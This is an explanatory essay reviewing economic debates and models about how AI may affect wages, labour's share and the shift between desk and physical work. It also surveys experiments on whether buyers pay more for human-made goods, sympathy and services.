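Imas cites Hubmer's results as evidence that spending can shift towards human work even while technology lowers labour's share. Trammell cites the same results, but notes that technology had the larger effect and suspects that new products are part of the reason. Hubmer's model has 362 fixed categories of goods, and Trammell interprets the growing use of machines within each one as new, machine-heavy products replacing older ones. That's plausible, but the categories are too broad to distinguish a new product from a cheaper way of making an old one.

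Labour's share of income fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). It fell again in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9%, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series.

The decline in labour's share is poor evidence about AI because it began long before AI did. GDN Online attributes it to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. Its report also describes output growing faster than wages, which lowers labour's share even if nobody's pay falls. Imas questions whether there has been a long decline, and told Patel about a paper that finds none when the same accounting rules are used throughout.

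### Where jobs go next and where they end up

In the April essay, Imas replies that Trammell is asking what happens to labour's share in the limit, as machines and machine-made products multiply without end. Imas is instead asking where spending and jobs will go in rich countries as AI makes standard goods cheap.

If these are separate questions, both economists could be right. Care and hospitality could add workers for decades while labour's share of income shrank. Imas's question is more useful than Trammell's to someone choosing a career today.

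In a comment under the essay, Trammell disputes the division, arguing that AI will speed up the invention of new goods as well as make existing ones cheaper, and that Imas's formal model leaves this out. Imas had suggested looking at what billionaires buy now, such as handmade clothes and hand-prepared food, to see what everyone might want later. Trammell replies that the rich have outspent the poor on human performance since the Dark Ages, yet people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then and still spend almost nothing on performers.

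Imas answers that medieval lords had no factory-made alternatives, whereas today's billionaires can buy any machine-made product and still choose to hire people. Trammell's argument is stronger, because billionaires can choose only among products that already exist. Their purchases aren't evidence of whether they would still want a private chef after another century of invention. Imas has since agreed that the two questions overlap more than the essay suggested.

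### Fifty million workers or half a percent of GDP

The economists also disagree about which jobs to count. Trammell estimates the size of the market for human-intrinsic goods from pay in arts, entertainment and recreation, which is less than 0.6% of GDP. Imas thinks performers are the wrong group and instead counts education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services, which together employ nearly 50 million Americans.

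The gap between these numbers looks larger than it is because one is a share of income and the other is a headcount. If 50 million people each earned the 2024 median wage of $49,500, they would earn about $2.5 trillion in total, or roughly 8% of GDP. That is more than ten times Trammell's figure, but only a small part of the half or more of national income that workers receive now.

The rest of the gap comes from how each economist defines human work. Trammell counts only human-intrinsic goods such as concerts. Trammell agrees that haircuts, nursing and teaching have been hard to do with less labour, but thinks this is mainly because no machine could match human hands and minds. Once one can, Trammell expects only people's preference for a human to protect those jobs.

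Imas instead classifies the job as a whole. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls pharmaceutical companies and tells patients what is wrong with them. If patients will pay more to hear the diagnosis from a person, Imas counts the doctor's job as relational, even if machines do all the other tasks.

Fifty million overstates the amount of work that customers want a person to do, because it counts everyone in whole sectors, including hospital billing clerks and restaurant dishwashers. Even for doctors, if machines took over nine-tenths of the work on each patient, the same number of patients would need only a tenth as many doctors. Keeping them all employed would take ten times as many visits, or much longer ones. Imas thinks cheaper services could attract enough extra customers to keep people employed, but only if demand responds strongly to price.

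Trammell's 0.6% is probably too low, since some patients and parents would surely pay extra for a human nurse or teacher. "We don't have any data," Imas told Patel. Imas wants researchers to ask people what they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and what they would pay if a person did just one of the tasks.

### Jobs that aren't worth automating

Some jobs might also stay with people because computing power is too valuable to use on those jobs. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), where computers can do every kind of work given a finite amount of computing power. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and "supplementary" if it can. Bottleneck work probably includes producing energy, advancing science and maintaining infrastructure. Restrepo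 counts hospitality, crafts, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as supplementary. In this world, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work for good.

Suppose the computing power needed to replace a waiter for an hour is worth $40 to a fusion laboratory. A restaurant would have to pay $40 for it, so the restaurant keeps a waiter who costs $25 an hour. But no waiter can earn more than $40 an hour, because the restaurant would switch to computing power. In Restrepo's model, everybody's pay is capped in this way by the cost of the computing power that could do their job.

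Labour's share then falls as computing power grows. If H is the amount of computing power it would take to replace all workers, and Q is the amount the economy has, labour's share can't exceed H/(Q + H). That limit is 50% when Q equals H and 1% when Q is 99 times H. Total pay can be the same in both cases, because all the growth has come from computers and gone to their owners.

Restrepo doesn't think a preference for human contact will stop labour's share from falling. If an AI system worked as well as a whole team of the world's best therapists, never got tired and was available at any hour, Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist. Restrepo also doubts that many would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine made it. In the model, a preference for people means that it takes more computing power to make up for the missing person, which raises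 the ceiling on a therapist's pay but doesn't remove it.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that no amount of computing power could replace an athlete, because fans care about human struggle and achievement. They also object to an important assumption in Restrepo's model, that doubling every input doubles what people get out of the economy. This rules out people getting tired of machine-made goods, as well as the shift in spending towards health care, entertainment and education as incomes rise. In Trammell's first model, labour receives nearly all income because people do get tired of machine-made goods, while in Restrepo's model extra computing power never becomes worthless.

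Restrepo is more hopeful about wages than about labour's share. In Restrepo's model, total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI, because otherwise a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and work and earn as they did before. This assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needed land or energy, it would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

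The guarantee covers workers as a group, so some can still lose. It is also relative to an economy with no automation of this kind. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one, because wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) uses a different model, in which data drives automation and the long-run result is explosive growth with stagnant wages.

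How workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful but the methods are missing, each breakthrough takes effect at once. People whose work can't yet be fully automated can then earn unusually high pay, until the last of their tasks can be automated and their pay drops suddenly.

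If labour's share fell close to zero, most people's incomes would depend on what they owned or what the government gave them. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, cites an estimate by Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, that 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in the capital markets.

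## The case that physical work will grow relative to desk work

Restrepo expects computers to eventually take over all bottleneck work, including infrastructure maintenance. Until robots can do the physical part, AI can plan a bridge repair in minutes but a person still has to do the welding. Several economists think this imbalance will move people from desk work into physical work, at least for a while.

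### Cheap plans and scarce builders

Suppose a new kitchen costs $50,000, with $10,000 going to design, permits, ordering and scheduling and $40,000 to building. If AI does the desk work for $1,000, the price falls to $41,000. Households that keep spending the same total on kitchens can then buy 22% more of them, which gives builders 22% more work. Builders can also charge more if there aren't enough of them to meet demand.

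Imas's argument depends on buyers valuing the person, but nobody in this example cares who fits the cupboards. The mechanism here is closer to Baumol's cost disease, except that the cheap and expensive things are parts of the same product. They are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

How much builders gain depends on how much of their work is desk work and how customers respond to lower prices. Fixing a burst pipe involves little paperwork, and homeowners won't need more of these repairs if the price falls.

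The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu apply the argument to the whole economy. *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* illustrates it with batting in baseball. Even a batter with an infinitely better brain couldn't hit every ball, because some are out of reach. Kording and Marinescu use the term "intelligence saturation" to mean that each extra bit of intelligence helps less if the physical means stay the same.

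### A worked example

In a simple model economy, output is 2DP/(D + P), where D is the amount of desk work and P the amount of physical work. Fifty people do each kind and each person does one unit of work, so output is 50. Workers earn what one more worker like them would add to output, which is 2D²/(D + P)² for a unit of physical work and 2P²/(D + P)² for a unit of desk work. Both wages are 0.5.

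AI then makes every desk worker ten times as productive. What happens to pay depends on how many people can change jobs:

| | Desk workers | Physical workers | Output | Desk pay | Physical pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After AI, nobody switches | 50 | 50 | 91 | 0.17 | 1.65 |
| After AI, ten people switch | 40 | 60 | 104 | 0.34 | 1.51 |
| After AI, everyone can switch | 24 | 76 | 115 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

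If nobody switches between desk and physical work, each desk worker produces ten times as much as before but earns a third as much, because a unit of desk work is worth about a thirtieth of what it was. Physical workers' pay more than triples, though they do the same work as before.

If everyone can switch, desk workers move into physical jobs until both kinds of job pay the same. Physical work then has three-quarters of the workers but no pay advantage. Physical jobs therefore pay more only if something stops people from moving into them, which would also limit the growth in those jobs.

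In this example, output also can't exceed 100 with 50 physical workers, however much desk work AI does. The first tenfold improvement raises output from 50 to 91, and the second raises it only to 99.

### Kording and Marinescu's model

Kording and Marinescu (2025) give a fuller version of this argument in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. Their intelligence sector covers all work that people can do remotely, and their physical sector covers all work that requires physical presence. The physical sector therefore includes surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as well as plumbing. Many of these jobs are also on Imas's list, but for a different reason. Imas thinks teachers will keep their jobs because families value the teacher, while Kording and Marinescu think a class needs an adult in the room.

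The intelligence sector combines workers with AI capital, and the physical sector combines them with physical capital such as buildings, tools and machines. Workers can move freely between the two. Kording and Marinescu keep the amount of capital fixed, raise the share of intelligence tasks that AI performs from zero to 100%, and calculate wages at each step.

Automation pushes wages up by making desk work cheaper, which makes physical work more valuable, as it did for the kitchen builders. But it also pushes wages down, because people who lose desk jobs move into physical ones, where they share a limited stock of tools and buildings and each extra worker adds less output. In the baseline version of the model, wages rise if automation increases output by a larger percentage than it increases the physical sector's share of workers. If output grows by 10% while that share grows by 20%, from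 30% to 36% of workers, wages fall.

In the baseline scenario from Marinescu and a coauthor, wages rise at first and then fall. In an interview described in Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, Marinescu said wage growth may slow once about a third of cognitive tasks are automated. The pair roughly estimate that ordinary computers had already automated about 14% of these tasks by 2018.

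This pattern is only a possibility, because Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's settings to illustrate it. One is the physical sector's weight in the economy, which they set at 0.20. At 0.35, wages keep rising until automation is complete. Doubling the stock of physical capital also raises the peak wage, so they recommend subsidising investment in it.

They cite computers as evidence of saturation. Processors became about twice as fast every two years for decades, yet information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual economic growth. That fits their theory, but it could also be because companies were slow to learn how to use computers.

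Other economists assume a similar imbalance in their models. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), AI complements manual workers more than cognitive ones, so the extra pay for cognitive work shrinks as AI grows. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the source of Kording and Marinescu's intelligence sector, has no protected physical sector, and wages in its model collapse as the economy approaches full automation.

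### When AI replaces desk workers

Desk workers in the worked example kept their jobs and used AI to do more. Suppose instead that AI replaces all 50 of them and they all find physical jobs, making 100 physical workers. Their pay, which was 0.50 before AI, now depends on how much desk work AI does:

| Desk work done by AI | Output | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50, as much as the people it replaced | 67 | 0.22 |
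| 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 167 | 1.39 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 2.00 |

If AI only matches the people it replaces, everyone's pay falls by more than half, including that of people already in physical jobs. Wages recover only once AI does twice as much desk work as the people it replaced did. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) likewise argues that workers benefit only if AI vastly outperforms them.

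Kording and Marinescu find something similar when the amount of AI grows as automation proceeds. If AI takes over all intelligence tasks in five years and the amount of AI doubles every two years, wages no longer fall. If it doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. The danger to physical workers is therefore greatest if companies use AI to cut staff without producing much more.

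### If a video call will do

All these results assume that physical and desk output are hard to swap for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below one for complements and above one for substitutes. The worked example uses 0.5.

Replacing the formula with (√D + √P)²/4 raises the elasticity to 2. Again, 50 workers of each kind start out earning 0.5. When desk workers become ten times as productive and nobody switches, desk pay rises to 3.29 and physical pay only to 1.04. If everyone can switch, 91 of the 100 end up in desk work, and all earn 2.75. Most workers move to desk work because people readily accept its output in place of physical output.

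No one has measured this elasticity directly. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, borrowed from estimates of how easily American manufacturers swap machines for workers. In their model, wages after full automation are higher than before automation began if the elasticity is 0.5, and much lower if it is 0.9.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that remote and non-remote work can easily substitute for each other. It estimates that automating all remote work would double the economy in the most conservative case and multiply it by more than ten in an optimistic one. The worked example rules out growth near the larger figure, because unlimited desk work there would at most double output, or quadruple it if every worker moved to physical work.

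Measures of substitution from today's economy probably exaggerate how far digital services can replace physical ones. Once doctors have moved routine appointments to video, the surgery and physical examinations that remain have to be done in person. Kording and Marinescu point out that school districts that taught remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic had significantly worse results. On the other hand, Trammell expects people to spend more time on machine-made entertainment, and an evening with an AI-made film can replace a restaurant meal or a concert. Substitution is probably easier in leisure than in housing, food or medicine.

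Online services that replace in-person ones make the economy larger but hurt physical workers' wages while automation is under way. Kording and Marinescu suggest taxing these services during that period, which would protect wages but raise prices for customers.

### How easily desk workers can move

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, add the difficulty of changing occupations. They divide American workers into a cognitive group, 62% of the total, whose work AI can take over, and everyone else. They also assume an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. Their scenarios run to 2030 and are not forecasts, so they attach no probabilities to them:

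| Scenario for 2030 | Share of all tasks AI performs | Cognitive pay | Pay in other jobs | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +0.4% | +1.1% | 2.9% |
| Substantial | 12% | −0.3% | +5.9% | 4.5% |
| Extreme | 30% | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% |

The pay figures are differences from a world without AI. In a column for the newsletter Breitbart Business Digest, John Carney and Alex Marlow saw a possible "blue-collar renaissance" in the substantial scenario. Welborn (2026) republished the column as *The Blue-Collar Boom Inside Anthropic’s AI Model*.

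In the extreme scenario, total pay is only 0.5% higher than it would be without AI, although the economy is 32% larger. Owners of capital receive nearly all the gain, and higher pay for electricians and cleaners roughly offsets office workers' losses. Jobs outside cognitive work pay so much more largely because cognitive workers can't move into them fast enough. Once everyone has had time to move, all workers in the model earn the same wage.

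Korinek and colleagues also divide jobs differently from Kording and Marinescu. Their cognitive group includes teachers and registered nurses, so nurses can't learn much about what to expect from the pay figures for "other jobs".

In US survey data from 2010 to 2019, 19% of unemployed people from cognitive jobs who found work took a non-cognitive job. The share was 28% for sales and office workers but only 10% for managers and professionals. The extreme scenario assumes that switching becomes much harder because so many people would be trying at once.

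*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds that since the arrival of large language models, the rates at which workers find and switch jobs have fallen more for those highly exposed to AI than for others. In *WFH, AI, and Labor Markets*, Davis (2024) expected AI to cause less hardship than the loss of manufacturing jobs did, and expected no large-scale job losses from AI within ten years.

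Desk workers face several obstacles to moving into physical work. An accountant who wants to become an electrician needs years of training and, in many places, a licence. The houses that need wiring may be in another state, and a family and a mortgage can make it hard to relocate. A 58-year-old with a bad back may not be able to do the work at all.

These obstacles are lower for delivery, warehouse work, cleaning and home care, which take much less training, so displaced office workers will probably crowd into those jobs first. The people already doing them would face the most competition, while licensed trades could keep their higher pay for longer. Autor and Thompson warn that automation doesn't always push people into less skilled work, because the effect depends on which tasks it removes. But a desk worker who has lost the whole job and can't afford to retrain has few other options.

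### When robots arrive

The case that physical work will grow holds only as long as machines can't do that work cheaply. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this condition to Restrepo's account of computing power. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find effortless, such as walking and picking up objects, often take far more computing power than logic or mathematics. If some essential physical task can never be automated, labour's share of income settles above zero instead of falling towards it.

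In Bara's numerical example, computers can do physical work, but it takes ten million times as much computing power as desk work. The world's computing power grows by about 22% a year. Computers take over desk work after about 12 years, and labour's share falls from 100% to 50%. After about 92 years they take over physical work too, and the share falls to zero.

The 92-year figure shouldn't reassure anyone much, because Bara describes the inputs as rough estimates and the date is very sensitive to the growth rate. If computing power doubled every six months, the same calculation would give about 13 years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the robots' bodies, which would make the date later.

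Kording and Marinescu think robots are unlikely to replace people in all physical work, because complex robots are expensive and regulation could raise their cost. If robots took over only some physical tasks, Kording and Marinescu would redraw the boundary and apply the same model to the work that still needed people. One reader of their article objected that AI could design the robots, and the factories to build them, much faster than people have.

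Higher pay for physical work would make robots more attractive. In the worked example, a robot can do one physical worker's job for 1.00. Before AI, the worker earns 0.50, so no company would buy the robot. After AI raises that pay to 1.65, every company would buy it, and pay would fall to 1.00 as robots took over part of the work. If the robot's cost later dropped to 0.40, physical workers would earn less than they did before AI.

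## Experiments on whether buyers value a human provider

Several research teams have tested whether customers will pay extra for human work. They offer people the same or nearly the same thing and change only who is said to have made or provided it. The results often depend on whether real money is involved, because people may say they prefer human work and then not pay more for it.

### Handmade goods before AI

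The idea that human work earns more is much older than AI. In 1899 the economist Thorstein Veblen compared a handmade silver spoon with a machine-made copy in cheap metal. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* recounts his claim that even if the two looked identical, people would value the handmade spoon more once they knew which it was, partly because owning it displays wealth.

In four studies reported in *The Handmade Effect*, Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015) described products as either handmade or machine-made, and people found the handmade ones more attractive. Much of the effect came from a sense that handmade things contain love. Describing a gift as handmade made people keener to give it to someone they loved, but not to a more distant acquaintance.

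Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) compared human work with robots' work in *Preference for Human (vs. Robotic) Labor Is Stronger in Symbolic Consumption Contexts*. As the title indicates, the preference for human work was stronger for goods that express something about their owner. By that logic, a buyer would care more about who made a wedding ring than about who made its box.

Much of this evidence consists of ratings and stated intentions, and it concerns machines that carried out somebody else's design. Generative AI can also create the design, so it competes with the potter on ideas as well as handwork.

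### A market for computer games

In three studies with 1,025 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann built a small market to test whether buyers value a human provider. People and an AI designed more than 1,600 computer games for the market.

In the first study, 296 Americans each designed three games, starting from plain black-and-white ones such as falling blocks or a bat and ball. For each game, they had three rounds of messages to ask an AI coding agent for changes, and they tried out the result between rounds. For the AI-designed games, a language model received one instruction, to make the starting game "much more creative, engaging, and fun to play". It wrote a single paragraph for the same coding agent and couldn't test or revise the result, so this setup favoured the human designers.

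As buyers, the participants then tried a game and named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A spinner picked a random price, and anyone who had offered more paid that price out of their bonus and got the game. Since an offer affected only whether the sale happened, not the price, buyers did best by naming exactly what the game was worth to them.

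On average they offered 37 cents for the games people had designed and 47 cents for the AI's.

Professionals did no better. In the second study, 180 people from the games industry, graphic design and online content creation designed games under the same rules. In the third, 549 new buyers made offers for games by the amateurs, the professionals and the AI. The buyers offered more for the AI's games than for the professionals', and rated the AI's games more fun, more creative and more polished.

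One likely reason is that an AI can generate ideas with almost no effort. Amateurs wrote about 60 words of instructions per game and professionals wrote 89, while the AI wrote 235. Even among the games that buyers liked best, those designed by the AI earned more.

Amateur designers predicted that their games would beat the AI's by 9 cents, and professionals predicted 17 cents. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

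Some buyers knew who had designed each game and others didn't. The human premium is the amount by which the AI's lead shrinks when buyers know:

| | AI's lead, no labels | AI's lead, with labels | Premium for the human label | Rough range the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents | 4.3 cents | −4 to 13 cents |
| First and third studies together | 6.8 cents | 6.0 cents | 0.8 cents | −5 to 7 cents |

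The last column is a 95% range implied by the paper's significance tests. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude there is no evidence of a preference for human-made games, but the combined data are consistent with a premium of up to about 7 cents, nearly a fifth of what buyers offered for a human-designed game. A premium that large would be just enough to offset the AI games' higher quality.

Buyers had noticed the labels, since they remembered them correctly for 93% of games. In the first study, they had also just designed games themselves, so they knew how much effort it took.

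In the third study, Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether buyers wanted to support the designer. Some buyers learned that the designer would receive whatever they offered, and others learned that their offer wouldn't affect the designer's pay. The two groups behaved alike.

The experiment's label probably weakened any preference for people, because it described the human designer as a participant "who worked with an AI". Buyers were therefore choosing between an AI with a person's guidance and one without it. That guidance consisted of three typed requests, and buyers might not pay extra for that even if they would for a hand-thrown bowl.

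Conlon and Schwardmann point out other limits. Prices were small, although buyers offered about twice the per-minute price of a cinema ticket. Play lasted about a minute, and designing a game took minutes instead of weeks. They expect the result to apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about stars in music or books, or about scientific research. They also accept that something other than a label, such as getting to know a particular maker, might lead buyers to prefer human work.

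The designers' own experience is relevant to Collier's worry about what people will respect one another for. Four in five were at least moderately proud of their games, and on average amateurs would have paid 41 cents to do the design task rather than skip it. After watching the AI design a game, people made better games but were slightly less proud of them.

### Prints that nobody else can have

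Anyone can copy a computer game, so it is a poor test of Imas's theory, which depends on people wanting what others can't have. Imas and the economist Kristof Madarasz tested that part directly by telling some participants that a random group of people would be unable to get a product. Offers for it roughly doubled. Participants were anonymous, so they couldn't show off, and because the exclusion was random, it wasn't a sign of quality.

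This finding is about scarcity and would apply to a machine-made product too. Imas and Graelin Mandel tested the effect of a human maker in a later experiment, where people bid on physical art prints whose descriptions differed in how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy instead of one of many raised a print's value by 44% if a person had made it and by 21% if an AI had.

The 44% is the premium for a human-made print being the only copy, not for it being human-made. Suppose a print sells for $10 when there are many copies, whoever made it. The only copy would then sell for $14.40 if it was human-made and $12.10 if it was AI-made, so the human maker adds $2.30, or 19%, and only when the print is unique. If the human-made and AI-made prints start at different prices, the premium could be larger or smaller. Imas's essay gives the percentages without sample sizes, so it's hard to judge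 how precise they are.

Lane, Pickard and Walker reached a different conclusion in *No silver lining* (2025), a laboratory experiment in which people bid for artworks. The subtitle describes the result as "consumer indifference between human and AI production". They have since run a larger test with Timo Heinrich and describe the method in their registered plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026).

In the larger test, British adults have £12 each to spend, and some bid on prints while others bid on mugs with a haiku on them. The researchers first remove any picture or poem whose origin people can guess. In each of ten rounds, four people make sealed bids for an item. At the end, the researchers pick one round to count, and the highest bidder in that round gets the item and pays the second-highest bid. As in the games market, this makes it sensible to bid what the item is worth to you. With 252 people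 per group, the test should detect a difference of about 60 pence in the average bid.

The team predicted in advance that an AI label would lower bids for both prints and mugs. Judging by its title, the resulting paper, *A Silver Lining?* (July 2026), may revise their earlier finding of indifference.

In these auctions each bidder sees only human work or only AI work. That may matter, because some evidence suggests that people value a human maker mainly in contrast to AI. Columbia Business School describes experiments that mixed 14 little-known pictures by famous artists, including Gauguin and Warhol, with 14 AI imitations of their styles. Participants couldn't reliably tell them apart. In one exercise people valued art labeled as AI-made 62% less. A human label raised a work's value only when people saw it beside work with an AI label.

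Participants estimated value without having to buy anything. If the contrast effect carries over to spending, human makers would gain more from being rare among AI products than from a label alone. In a related study reported by MIT Sloan, Yunhao Zhang and a co-author found that labels made people like human work more without making them like AI work less.

Makers may lose part of this advantage if they use AI as an assistant. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, the paper behind the Columbia findings, reports that people placed a lower value on work with an AI label even when the AI had only helped a human artist. People who had first looked at art made by AI alone gave the artist more credit for such joint work. The penalty for AI assistance is another reason to expect little from the label in the games market, where every designer had used an AI.

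### Liking a story and paying for its ending

People favor human work far more in their ratings than in their spending. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured both in the same 654 Americans. They gave them a biography of the author Jason Brown, followed by a short story presented as typical of his work but written by GPT-4 in his style. Half the readers were told that an AI had written the story, while the rest continued to believe it was Brown's.

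The story is about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. It stopped as the professor began replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment. Readers then stated the most they would give up from a 50-cent bonus to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. As in the games market, whether they got the ending depended on a random price.

Readers offered about 18 cents whether or not they believed an AI had written the story, and the two groups' offers differed by only 0.2 cents. The groups also differed negligibly in minutes of typing and spent about the same time reading. Yet those who believed an AI had written the story rated it clearly lower, especially for authenticity and literary merit.

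Afterwards, 37% of readers said they would pay more for human writing. Most of them said it was more meaningful, and nearly two-thirds said they cared about writers' livelihoods. These readers rated the AI-labelled story most harshly, but they offered to pay no less for its ending.

This experiment is also some evidence against the idea that buyers pay more when they know who made something. Readers who thought Brown wrote the story had read a short biography of Brown and still didn't pay more. But reading a short biography is very different from knowing someone, and many readers had probably never heard of Brown before.

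Abel and Johnson mention two reasons the result might not hold elsewhere. Readers made their offers halfway through the story, when they already wanted to know what happened, so an AI label might still put people off starting one. They also made their offers in private, whereas some buyers may pay for human work partly so that others can see them do it.

Other studies that collect only opinions usually find a penalty for AI. Open Forum's essay describes 16 experiments in which people thought less of creative writing after learning that an AI had produced it. ProMarket (2026) reports that consumers prefer AI songs until they are told that AI made them.

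People can act on a preference for human-made work only if they know who made it, and their guesses are biased. *Beauty Is Human* analyses an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and picked a favourite. They tended to think their favourite was human-made, even when it wasn't. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those who liked AI art most. The hostile group was more likely to believe that its AI favourites were human-made. Without labels, buyers who want only human art may well end up paying for AI art.

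AI work can win bids even when buyers know AI made it. *The Creativity of AI* (Prisse, 2026) reports an auction of commissioned drawings and AI versions of them, in which the AI versions of the watercolour landscapes drew higher bids.

### Comfort from a person

People seem to care more about the source when they are receiving sympathy. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), by Anat Perry and colleagues, covers nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described a personal emotional situation and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs.

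Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. This held for short and long replies and for several language models. Most of the effect came from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. That makes sense, because it is hard to believe a machine that says "I'm so sorry, I know how that feels," even though a good summary of someone's problem is useful from any source.

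Participants who suspected the human author of using AI rated the reply lower, though no one had told them that AI was involved. A therapist or nurse who lets software draft messages to patients may therefore lose some of what the patient values, even if the messages get better.

The studies in this series also tested whether people would wait longer for human sympathy. According to The Jerusalem Post, participants were willing to wait days for a human reply when they could have had one from a chatbot immediately, which is stronger evidence that they valued the human than a rating would be. But the exchanges were brief, as Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* notes, and the results might differ in a long relationship with either a person or a chatbot.

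Most people in these studies didn't know who had really written to them. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose the source and then gave them replies from that source. Participants imagined themselves in a painful situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in the night, and then drew a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". They did this 20 times. Undergraduates wrote the human replies, and ChatGPT wrote the others.

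In the first study, people chose the human deck 57% of the time, although they rated the AI's replies almost a point higher on a seven-point scale and thought those replies showed more effort. The pattern held in a second study with students.

A third study used better human replies, some by trained crisis responders. The AI's lead in the ratings shrank to about a fifth of a point, and people chose the human deck 62% of the time. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and later received replies from the sources they had picked. They again preferred a human but rated the AI higher.

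People in these studies gave up something they liked better to hear from a person, so the preference is real, but it is mild. In the first study, a quarter of participants chose the AI in most rounds even though choosing the human deck was free. If a person's reply cost $50 and the machine's was free, the 57% share choosing the human would surely drop.

Effort may explain part of what people wanted. In the second study, when people rated a reply one point higher for effort, they rated its empathy one point higher if a person had written it, but only 0.6 points higher if an AI had. People value a sign that someone took trouble over them, much as Fuchs and colleagues found that buyers see love in handmade goods.

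People seem to care less about the source of sympathy when it is meant for someone else. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to judge replies to other people's experiences. The judges found the AI more compassionate than crisis responders and preferred its replies even when they knew which ones it had written. An insurer or hospital manager who compares transcripts might therefore see no reason to pay for a person, even though the patient would see one.

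### Job interviews and late payments

Two field experiments replaced people with AI in real businesses. In both, someone other than the person speaking with the AI paid for the service.

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that was hiring mostly for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. About 70,000 applicants were interviewed by a human recruiter, interviewed by an AI voice agent, or given a choice between the two. Human recruiters still made every hiring decision. Applicants who spoke to the AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. They rated the experience about as highly as the other applicants did.

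Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI, whereas people who wanted comfort preferred a human. Many people would rather not have a human watching them in a job interview, and applicants with lower test scores were more likely to pick the AI. Convenience may also have played a part. Recruiters who conduct first-round interviews can't count on applicants asking for a human.

*How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers in collecting debt from borrowers who had missed a payment. Human callers recovered substantially more money. Switching from AI to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but not all. A year later, borrowers whose first calls came from an AI had still repaid less and were more likely to have missed later payments.

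Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding than a promise to a person. If so, the human caller is valuable to the lender because borrowers find a person harder to refuse, though borrowers might well prefer the machine.

Neither experiment isolates a human premium, because the AI and the people didn't do the job equally well. The AI interviewers drew out more useful information than the recruiters, and the human debt collectors may have been better at the conversation. No borrowers heard the same call labeled as human in one case and as AI in another. Voice models have improved since, so the collectors' lead could shrink if it came from skill, but it should persist if it came from borrowers' sense of obligation.

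### Why the results differ

Whether buyers value a human provider probably depends mostly on what they are buying. A game entertains for a minute no matter who designed it. A sympathetic message is partly a claim that somebody cares, and the claim is false if nobody wrote it. Most goods and services combine both kinds of value. A patient may be happy to get dosage instructions from a screen but still want a person to deliver bad news. A nurse's job could then survive but involve much less work, unless hospitals use the saved time to give each patient more of a nurse's attention.

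Rarity helps explain why the results for art prints differ from those for the games and the short story. Imas and Mandel found that a human maker added the most value when there was only one copy, whereas the players and readers had no reason to think theirs was the only one. This suggests that being human would add little value for a songwriter with a million streams and more for a portrait painter. Evidence from online markets, where copies are plentiful, is mixed. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes an image platform where AI raised sales and crowded out human creators, while Fortune (2026) reports on shoppers who seem to avoid obviously AI-made apps.

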